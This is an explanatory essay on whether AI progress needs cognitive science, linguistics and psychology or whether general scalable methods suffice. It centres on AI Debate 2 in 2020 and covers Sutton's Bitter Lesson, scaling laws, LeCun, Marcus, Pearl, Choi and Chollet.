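# Does AI progress need cognitive science, linguistics and psychology, or do general scalable methods suffice?

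## What was in dispute at AI Debate 2 in December 2020

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how much they need to know about minds. Some hold that machines can't reason and use language as well as people do until engineers build in, or at least learn from, what psychology, linguistics and neuroscience have found out about human thought. Others hold that engineers should rely on general methods, which are learning or search procedures that work across many subjects and improve with more computation. Much of the recent effort behind such methods has gone into scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, its data or the computation that goes into it.

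The dispute centred on deep learning. A deep-learning system is a neural network made of many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, was the best-known LLM at the time.

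The participants all accept that learning from data is useful, but they disagree about what a system needs before it starts learning. Built-in structure is knowledge or machinery that designers put into a system before it learns, such as rules of logic or a scheme for representing causes and effects. A neurosymbolic system, often called a hybrid, combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules.

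On 23 December 2020, sixteen scholars from several fields discussed the question at AI Debate 2, an online event. Its subtitle, "Moving AI Forward: An Interdisciplinary Approach", implied that other disciplines could contribute to AI but did not specify what.

### Four things that "need" can mean

The claim that AI needs the sciences of mind covers at least four claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

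On the most ambitious reading, the sciences of mind tell designers what structure to build into AI systems. The usual example is vision. The neuroscientist Koch (2015), in *The Neuroscience of Intelligence*, traced deep learning back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize for working out the circuitry of the visual cortex. Convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, have a similar layout. Each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image, and later layers combine the features that earlier layers detect. The designer fixes this layout before the network receives any images.

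A more modest reading is that brains and minds suggest ideas for general algorithms. One speaker at a 2023 panel organised by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) gave two examples. Dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, came from thinking about how neurons sometimes fail to fire when they should. The rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for any negative input and passes any other input on unchanged, became popular after colleagues told the speaker that it was a much better model of a neuron than the smooth curve then in use. Neither contains knowledge of any particular subject, so using both is consistent with a firm belief in scaling.

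The study of minds can also supply tests for AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, said at AI Debate 2 that scientists had identified object recognition as a critical function of human cognition, and that this led to benchmarks such as the ImageNet competition, which Li helped to create. (The remark comes from ZDNet's report, part of which survives in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI Debate 2*.) Cognitive science suggested what to measure in this case but did not determine how systems should do it, and the systems that came to do best were deep networks that learned from large numbers of labelled pictures.

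Lastly, AI developers may need knowledge of people in order to align their systems, or make them reliably do what people want. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that a system that learns human values by asking people questions will absorb the biases and reasoning errors in their answers. They called for experiments on people, if necessary with humans playing the part of the AI, to find out which ways of asking give good answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, have since run two studies of that general kind, in which people checked the work of a model they knew was usually but not always right. They also re-examined earlier, more hopeful results and concluded that the human checkers had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. The UK's AI Security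 Institute now funds work on the problem, and its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, credits Irving and Askell for many of its questions, such as whether to give more weight to confident raters. Even so, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, judged that cognitive science had so far played only "a limited role" in how companies develop the most advanced systems.

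These distinctions matter because the best-known statement of the opposing view applies to only part of the list. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods given more computation beat methods that rest on human knowledge. If Sutton is right, designers should be wary of building what psychologists know about thought into their systems. That doesn't imply that they should ignore psychologists when choosing a benchmark, still less that they can do without any understanding of the people whose judgements train the model.

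### From one debate to the next

AI Debate 2 grew out of *The Best Way Forward For AI*, a debate held on 23 December 2019 at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning needed symbols and ideas from other disciplines, while Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that it could reach general intelligence by developing its own methods. Smith (2020) reported in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* that the two already shared some ground on hybrid systems. They differed more over terminology and the history of their methods.

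Exactly a year later, Marcus returned to moderate a second debate, which he organised with Vincent Boucher of the group Montreal.AI. Bengio did not take part. According to the technology news site Synced, Marcus described the 2019 question as whether big data and deep learning alone are enough to reach artificial general intelligence, and the new one as "how can we take AI to the next level?" The change of question is not neutral, because a person who thinks that scaling is enough can answer the new one briefly, and an evening with sixteen speakers makes sense mainly for those who expect a longer answer.

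The organisers' page, *AI Debate 2* (2020), divides the speakers into three panels:

| Panel | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Architecture and Challenges | Fei-Fei Li, Judea Pearl, Robert Ness, Luis Lamb, Richard Sutton, Yejin Choi, Ken Stanley |
| Insights from Neuroscience and Psychology | Daniel Kahneman, Christof Koch, Adam Marblestone, Doris Tsao, Barbara Tversky |
| Towards AI We Can Trust | Ryan Calo, Celeste Kidd, Margaret Mitchell, Francesca Rossi |

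About 3,500 people registered in advance. The blogger gigasquid, who watched the event, wrote in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* that it was "not really a debate" but a showcase of three-minute talks with some discussion. Pearl evidently found the time limit tight, and afterwards posted the talk he would have given with six minutes. Speakers had little time to answer one another, so the event is better evidence of what informed people believed at the end of 2020 than of which of them was right. Marcus and Boucher held a third debate in December 2022.

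### Where the speakers stood

The debate did not split between computer scientists defending general methods and psychologists and neuroscientists defending their own subjects. Pearl and Choi, both computer scientists, argued that a system needs knowledge of the world that present methods do not get from data. Stanley, who worked at OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3, wanted AI researchers to study evolution, because nobody had yet written an algorithm that keeps inventing as nature does. The psychologist Celeste Kidd, on the third panel, was concerned that biased systems strengthen the biases of the people who use them. Kidd did not discuss architecture or scale, and this claim about human belief belongs with the case for social science in alignment.

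The neuroscientists did not agree among themselves either. The programme of readings in Boucher's *AI Debate 2* (2020) lists Koch, then chief scientist of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, under the title "Don't look (anymore) at neuroscience for help with AI". The "(anymore)" implies that neuroscience had helped before. Five years earlier, in the same abstract that credited Hubel and Wiesel, Koch had predicted that research on the neurons behind human intelligence would help engineers to build human-level AI. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Koch calls the brain "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe", but a scientist can believe that and still doubt that engineers will gain much by copying it. Two other speakers on Koch's panel chose titles that point the opposite way. Tsao, who studies vision in macaques, offered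 "insights from neuroscience" on how the brain builds a model of the world, and Marblestone spoke on "Leveraging neuro-technology for AI".

Sutton took his main idea from the neuroscientist David Marr, who had argued that one must understand any information-processing machine at three levels: the computational theory (what the machine computes and why), the algorithm and its representations, and the hardware. For a pocket calculator, these are arithmetic, a procedure such as carrying digits, and a chip. Sutton complained that AI has very little computational theory. According to VentureBeat's January 2021 report of the talk, he said that textbooks define AI as getting machines to do what people do, and that the dispute between neural networks and symbols is about "how you achieve something, as if we understood already" what that something is.

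Sutton's candidate for the missing theory was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. The theory names a goal, which is to maximise an arbitrary reward signal, and derives from it what the system has to compute:

- a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions;
- a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation;
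- a generative model, which predicts how the world will respond.

The word "arbitrary" means that the theory describes the form of intelligent behaviour and leaves out everything particular to human beings, including what they want and what they know at birth. This makes it compatible with "The Bitter Lesson", which Sutton had set as the reading for the talk. The listed title called reinforcement learning "the" computational theory of intelligence, but in the talk Sutton called it the first such theory and allowed that others might be worth exploring. So the leading advocate of general methods did take a standard for stating the problem from the sciences of mind, but not a mechanism to build into AI systems.

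Li's talk was about finding AI's next "north star", a problem that could guide the field as object recognition had. Li drew on evolution and on the development of children and animals, which learn by moving about and acting on things. The AI systems of 2020 mostly learned from data that people had collected and labelled. Li therefore proposed agents that perceive and act as the next goal, and described a "fundamentally critical loop between perception and actuation" that drives learning, planning and reasoning. The loop is also central to *From Words to Worlds*, Li's November 2025 essay on spatial intelligence. In September 2026 Li's company, World Labs, released *Atlas*, a single network for text, images, video and 3D scenes that improves with more training computation. The goal came from biology, but the company is pursuing it largely by scaling a general method, so the two camps disagree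 less in this case than their slogans suggest.

Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the Nobel Prize in economics, corrected how AI researchers were using two terms they had eagerly adopted from his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch et al., 2020), whose authors included the panellist Francesca Rossi, loosely compared System 1 to machine learning and System 2 to the older techniques of logic, search and planning. The comparison suggests that deep learning already provides the intuition, so designers of a hybrid need only add a reasoning module on top. Kahneman had given this idea some support at a conference in February 2020. According to *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020), he said there that deep learning needed a symbolic System 2 layer above it. But he also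 said that System 1 understands language, which contradicted Bengio's account of the two systems.

The organisers list Kahneman's talk in December as "System 1 is not non-symbolic", and a machine-made transcript appears in HackerNoon's *Artificial Intelligence Drawing Inspiration From Human Capabilities*. Kahneman began by distinguishing the systems by how we experience them, saying that System 1 is what happens to you and System 2 is what you do. He granted that any activity we would call non-symbolic belongs to System 1, but said that System 1 also contains much else. "It knows language for one thing", he said, since intuitive thoughts arrive in words, and it includes high-level skills that have become automatic.

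Kahneman also argued from surprise. We accept most events as a normal continuation of what came before, neither expected nor surprising. When something does surprise us, it does so immediately and without effort. This requires System 1 to have a representation of the world, which Kahneman compared to a simulation, rich enough to distinguish normal events from abnormal ones. Comparing what happened with what might have happened is counterfactual thinking. Common sense and an understanding of causes must therefore belong to System 1, not to System 2, where the simple recipe would put them.

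If Kahneman was right, adding a reasoning module to a 2020 network would have left a gap in the network itself, the part that designers thought they had finished. Booch and colleagues had recognized part of this problem. They wrote that human System 1 builds rough models of the world and fills gaps in knowledge by causal inference, and that machine learning still lacked causality and common sense, among other things. Kahneman did not say how a machine should acquire such a model of the world. Designers might have to build it in, or a large enough network might learn it from data. His description of System 1 is consistent with both possibilities, though it does give AI researchers something to test for.

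The terms System 1 and System 2 have since shifted in meaning. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from cognitive science, matches System 1 to a single pass through a neural network and System 2 to slower computation in many steps. Examples of the latter are searching through possible moves and chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In this usage, one trained network can do both kinds of thinking, so the distinction between System 1 and System 2 is no longer the same as the one between neural networks and symbols.

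## The case that general methods suffice

The case for general methods rests mostly on history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in one subfield after another. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into a program, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. Later the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough then comes from people who instead put more computation into search or learning.

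Sutton's explanation is the falling cost of computation, which has dropped exponentially for decades. If a researcher's computer never got faster, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can't use it fall behind those that can. Sutton granted that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but he thought they do in practice, because working on one leaves less time for the other, and because hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

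Chess shows how a method can turn computation into skill. A chess program searches by considering each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ten half-moves ahead means considering up to 35¹⁰ positions, or nearly three quadrillion. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard shortcut, skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. At best, it cuts the number to roughly its square root, about 50 million. Each extra half-move then multiplies the work by about six, so a computer that is six times faster can search one half-move further without any new ideas about chess.

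IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalled that many chess researchers were dismayed and objected that people don't play that way. The match showed that a program could win without thinking like a person, but Deep Blue still relied on a great deal of human chess knowledge, more than Sutton's essay suggests. Its engineers, with help from grandmasters, hand-picked the roughly 8,000 features it used to score positions.

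Go is a cleaner case, and one that depends on learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random play. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used this information to find better moves. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same approach to beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, but it had used a great deal of computation beforehand to learn the game.

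Board games favour this approach because their rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games against itself, so Sutton's case also needs his messier examples. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and they lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton chose all these examples, however. In September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he called the lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period and said it need not hold for the next 70 years.

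### What designers may build in

Sutton also wrote in his essay that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that designers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. Any scheme a designer can write down will be much simpler than the world it describes, so he argues that designers should instead build in methods that can discover good approximations.

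The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design survives inside the winning systems. His main example was the convolutional network. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, so designers make the network apply the same small filters at every position. This gives the network a useful inductive bias, meaning something that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Brooks thought a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation in training to learn this for itself. People also choose the rest of the network's architecture, plan its training and label its data. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without human knowledge, because people had only moved the intellectual work elsewhere.

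In his essay, Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers shouldn't build in, yet he praises modern vision networks for using only convolution and certain invariances. One of those invariances, treating an object the same way wherever it appears, is a symmetry. So Sutton accepts some built-in structure, and he needs a way to tell the good kind from the bad.

He came closest to giving one in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. "You need fancy algorithms", he said, but they should scale with computation. On this view, convolution is acceptable because it contains no facts about cats or road signs and leaves the network to learn them. A commenter on Brooks's post similarly suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones.

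The best answer to Brooks is a 2020 experiment by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google. They introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another, with much less built in about position than a convolutional network has. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but as well or better when trained on about 300 million. Although convolution resembles the visual cortex, it also followed Sutton's pattern, because it helped most when data was scarce.

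That doesn't resolve Brooks's complaint that we should count everything a solution requires, including data, electricity and human effort. The vision transformer replaced a piece of design that took little effort with hundreds of millions of pictures. Brooks also pointed out that Moore's law was slowing, which threatens Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper. Since then, AI companies have kept increasing their computation partly by spending much more on chips.

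### The scaling laws of 2020

When Sutton wrote his essay, nobody could say how much improvement a given amount of computation would buy. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave an answer for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured loss, a penalty that is high when a model gives a low probability to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next. As long as size and data grew in step, loss fell as a power law:

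loss ∝ (computation)^−0.05

More computation reduces the loss predictably, but each reduction takes a very large increase. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

The scaling hypothesis goes further than the law, holding that general abilities will follow if developers keep lowering the loss. The reasoning is that text depends on grammar, facts, arithmetic and what people want, so a network that predicts text well enough must eventually capture something of each. GPT-3, which was about a hundred times the size of its predecessor, made this more believable because it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. But developers can't tell from an 11% fall in loss which ability will appear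 next.

The link between loss and ability has still held up well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reported on internal measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently published. As loss improved, models got better at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and loss remained a useful measure while many benchmarks became obsolete.

### More computation or better algorithms

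People often confuse the claim that general methods suffice with the claim that more computation suffices. Someone who thinks more computation suffices expects progress to come from making existing systems bigger. General methods also include new algorithms that aren't tied to one subject.

The evidence now counts against the first claim, at least as a description of recent progress. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the company said that many "used considerably less" (quoted in backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user replied to backslashN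 that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

Outside estimates point in the same direction. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a three-year-old result would take about 1/216 of the original computation. Estimates vary widely, however. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of about three times a year for 2012 to 2023. The higher range includes gains from training after the text-prediction stage and follows only the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation.

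Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 shows how much that later training can matter. The two models had roughly the same loss after learning to predict text, but on an index of general capability, Lorica gives GPT-4o's score as 127 and o3's as 149. OpenAI trained o3 as a reasoning model, which is an LLM trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, a general method that was already decades old.

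Computation still matters as algorithms improve, because some algorithms help more when more computation is used. The transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018, and according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* its advantage grows as models get bigger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says many innovations bring little or no benefit in small training runs but a large one in big runs. A researcher without much computation might therefore try such an idea and discard it.

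Finding better algorithms also takes computation, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. In this model, ten times the computation for experiments, with the same labour, would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but they illustrate why Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the recent gains and still call computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

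Kaplan's statement doesn't cover where the ideas for the algorithms came from. A better algorithm would count as algorithmic progress whether the idea came from trial and error, mathematics or a paper on human memory. The statement therefore isn't evidence for or against the view that AI needs the sciences of mind. To find out, one has to trace particular methods back to their origins.

### A general method with roots in psychology

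Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton himself developed, drew on research into animal conditioning. Sutton, whose first degree was in psychology, worked on it with Andrew Barto in the late 1970s and the 1980s.

Ivan Pavlov had shown that a dog that repeatedly hears a sound before getting food comes to salivate at the sound. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found that animals need more than this pairing to learn, though it had long seemed enough. He taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then added a light to the noise. The shock followed the light every time, but the rats learned very little about the light because the shock no longer surprised them. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this as an equation, in which an animal changes its expectations in proportion to the gap between what it gets and what all the cues together led it to expect.

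Their equation treats a trial as a single event, so it doesn't explain how an animal learns from a chain of events. Once a sound predicts food, for example, a dog can learn to respond to a light that comes before the sound, even if no food follows on those occasions. Sutton and Barto's solution was to learn from the difference between one prediction and the next. If V is the expected future reward in a situation, and we ignore any discount for distant rewards, the rule is:

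new V(now) = V(now) + α × [reward + V(next) − V(now)]

The number α sets how fast the system learns. In the dog's case, the sound raises the prediction of food, and the dog learns about the light from that rise.

Sutton explained the same process to Patel using chess. A player wants to win, but can't wait until the end of each game to find out which moves were good. Suppose a program gives itself a 50% chance of winning, then takes a piece and puts the chance at 70%. With α at 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position from 50% to 52% and becomes more likely to make such a move again. The rule contains nothing specific to chess, and Gerald Tesauro used it in the early 1990s to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that played at about the level of the best human players. Sutton regards AlphaGo as in some sense a scaled-up version of that work.

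In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague brought the idea back to biology, arguing that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal this kind of prediction error. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. After training, they fire at the cue that predicts the juice, and their activity drops if the juice doesn't come.

AI owes temporal-difference learning only partly to psychology. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that adjusted its estimate of a position towards its estimate of later ones, and he didn't get this from the theory of conditioning. But research on conditioning helped Sutton and Barto turn the idea into a general theory of learning. Temporal-difference learning is a general method, like dropout, so it is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*.

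### Why Sutton calls LLMs a dead end

In the September 2025 interview, Sutton argued that LLMs are a dead end, although many people treat his essay as a justification for scaling them. Following the AI pioneer John McCarthy, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A system that predicts text has no goal in this sense, he argued, because its predictions don't change the text that comes next. It therefore has a standard for whether a person would have given an answer, but none for whether the answer is right. It can predict what a person would say, but Sutton denied that it has a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including what its own actions will do. Once developers release an LLM, its weights (the strengths of its connections) stay fixed, even when events contradict its predictions.

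Some of this depends on the definition of intelligence. In a comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a reader objected that the goals an intelligent agent pursues needn't be its own, since we can easily imagine an intelligent servant.

Sutton also argued from psychology. He said that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that no basic animal learning process consists of imitating examples of correct behaviour. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but thought it "a small thing on top of" trial-and-error and prediction learning. He added that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Sutton was relying on the sciences of mind, as he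 had with Marr in 2020, this time to choose between general methods.

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied that imitation and reinforcement learning work well together. AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman. AlphaZero did better without them, but it used much more computation. Similarly, LLMs trained first on human text and then with reinforcement learning won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody knew how to train a system to do that from scratch. Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which run out but may still be a necessary step towards something better.

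The mathematics results do show that imitation can be a good starting point where a computer can check the answers. Sutton had already told Patel that he didn't find them decisive, because the consequences of a mathematical assumption can be computed, while the consequences of an action in the physical world have to be learned. Patel conceded that LLMs don't learn on the job, need far too much data and depend on a limited supply of human text, and he expected their successors to follow Sutton's vision. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that if a humanlike learner were really close, the companies' efforts to train skills into LLMs one by one would be "doomed".

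In 2026 Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital interview he was slightly less critical of LLMs than before. He called them a positive example of the bitter lesson because they showed what scaling could do, and a negative example because he expects their dependence on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning in the part of the world where it operates.

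The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys what a network learned before. Sutton called this "totally curable". One part of the cure is to give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change with each new example. Another is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with. Sutton hopes to combine the parts over the next couple of years. Oak Lab's long-term target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the human brain when he argued against Sutton in 2019. Javed admitted that this is impossible with current technology.

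### LeCun's alternative and the AAAI survey

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the late 1980s, also wants machines to learn nearly everything but doubts that LLMs will achieve this. His main objection is that text leaves out most of what animals know about the physical world. He also argues that a model that produces one word after another has no reliable way to plan.

LeCun proposed an alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A network is given part of a video and predicts an abstract summary of the rest instead of the individual pixels. The summary can omit details nobody can predict, such as how every leaf on a tree will move, and keep the car that is about to pass behind the tree. A planner could then use the trained network as a world model to compare possible actions before taking one. LeCun took some of the overall design from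 cognitive science and neuroscience, with separate modules for perception, memory and the world model, but the system learns most of what the modules contain.

LeCun gives reinforcement learning a much smaller role than Sutton does, because rewards carry little information. They disagree less than this suggests, since Sutton also says an agent should learn its model of the world from everything it senses, with reward as a small but crucial part. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is building world models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading promoter of scaling, has moved in a similar direction. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026.

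Many other researchers had similar doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They answered before any of the models of 2026 existed, and much of the progress since then has come from changes in training that respondents might or might not have counted as a current approach. The question also didn't cover what was missing. Sutton and LeCun could both have agreed with the 76%, and both think the missing part is a better general method of learning.

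## The case for built-in structure, tested on reasoning and new problems

Other researchers doubt that a better learning method would be enough. They think a learner also needs some built-in structure to start from, and they have looked for problems where more examples of the same kind would not help.

### Copying numbers and playing Frostbite

Gary Marcus gives a simple example in *The Next Decade in AI*, a paper from February 2020. The identity function returns whatever number it receives. Suppose a small neural network learns it from even numbers written in binary, so that 0010 gives 0010 and 0110 gives 0110. Given the odd number 1111, most people would answer 1111, but networks of the kind Marcus tested answer 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. The rules "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" both fit the training examples, and the network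 has no bias towards the one people prefer. A programmer avoids the problem by writing the rule with a variable, x, which can stand for any number.

Marcus concluded that robust AI needs hybrid systems that can operate on variables and start with some knowledge of space, time and causes. He argued that it also needs what he calls cognitive models, which keep track of the things in a situation and what has happened to them. He told GPT-2 that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, then asked where the clothes were. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house".

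The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Marcus in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* (2022). He doubted that people have neat world models either. He thought they have "complicated messy thought patterns" that approximate a world model when they work well, and he illustrated this by asking a five-year-old Marcus's questions. If he is right, a silly answer from an AI model may only show that its approximation is still poor, and more training could improve it.

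Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues made a more measurable case in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's DQN, a network trained by reinforcement learning, scored less than a tenth of what a professional games tester did, even though it had practised for about 924 hours and the tester for only two. Improved versions later came close to the tester's score, but one of them was still playing almost at random after five hours of practice.

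Lake and colleagues also imagined changing the goal of Frostbite. A person who knows the game can try to score as little as possible, or to get close to 300 points without going over. DQN would have to train again, because it had learned only how much each move was worth for the usual goal. Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to "start-up software" that children have early in life, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's aims. They didn't insist that all of it is innate.

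General methods have since become much faster learners. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, averaged about 190% of the human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play in each. It learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to test possible moves. It therefore builds a model of each game, as Lake's group wanted, but it starts with no built-in knowledge of objects or ice. On Frostbite, the game in the original comparison, it scored only about 300 points, while the human tester scored over 4,000.

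Practice time is also an odd comparison, since the tester brought decades of experience to those two hours and the networks started with random weights. Lake's group would say that the comparison is meant to show this difference. A supporter of general methods can answer that a network could also get its early experience from training, roughly as an LLM does before anyone gives it a game.

### What watching can't tell you

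Judea Pearl's argument is mathematical, so no amount of data can overturn it. Suppose two variables, X and Y, are each 1 half the time and 0 the rest, and they agree 90% of the time. Both are 1 in 45% of cases, both are 0 in another 45%, and they differ in 10%. These percentages would be the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so even a billion observations of the two variables would not show which is the cause.

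The two possibilities come apart when somebody reaches in and sets X to 1:

- if X causes Y, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9;
- if Y causes X, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5, because changing a copy has no effect on the original.

In Pearl's notation, "do" marks an action, as opposed to an observation. To choose between 0.9 and 0.5, a learner needs either an experiment or an assumption about what causes what. Pearl wants AI systems to represent such assumptions explicitly, as a diagram of causes that they can calculate with. The diagram would also let them answer questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

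This rules out less than it seems to, because text contains more than correlations. People write down the results of their experiments and say what they think caused what, and an LLM can learn from that. Pearl acknowledged in a 2023 interview with Amstat News that LLMs get around his restriction in this way. Repeating a known causal claim is still easier than discovering a new one, but AI agents can now run experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate an expert's experiments. The agent could then experiment in new situations and find causal links that had never appeared in its training data. Pearl's proof applies to systems that only observe, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learners, which also act.

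### Choi's forecast about common sense

Yejin Choi, who works on language and common sense, said at AI Debate 2 that "GPT-4, -5, or -6 may not cut it". People rarely write down what everyone knows, so she doubted that a bigger model trained on text would learn it.

An early result on one of Choi's own tests counted against the forecast. In 2019 she, Rowan Zellers and others had published HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday scene. People got over 95% right, and the best models at the time got under 50%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got 95.3%. In a TED talk that spring, Choi gave an example of a simple question that GPT-4 got wrong. Asked how long 30 pieces of clothing take to dry in the sun if five pieces take five hours, it answered 30 hours. In her talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, she was still describing models as having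 "jagged intelligence", meaning they do very well on some problems and fail on others that look easier.

She had also tried supplying the missing knowledge directly. Her group paid people to write down everyday inferences, such as what someone who helps a friend probably wants, and trained networks on the collection. Then Peter West and others in the group had GPT-3 write the inferences and used a second model to filter out the bad ones. The resulting collection was larger, more accurate and more varied than the one people had written. So GPT-3 already contained a good deal of unwritten common sense, although getting it out reliably took some filtering.

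### Chollet's test of unfamiliar problems

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that most benchmarks measure skill at particular tasks, which is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can achieve it on any one task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. A fair test therefore has to compare systems with roughly equal prior knowledge and experience.

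Chollet drew on developmental psychology to decide what prior knowledge his ARC-AGI puzzles should require. They require only core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, number, space and agents that Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists find in very young children. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet used psychology to design the test, but he left open how a system should acquire the knowledge.

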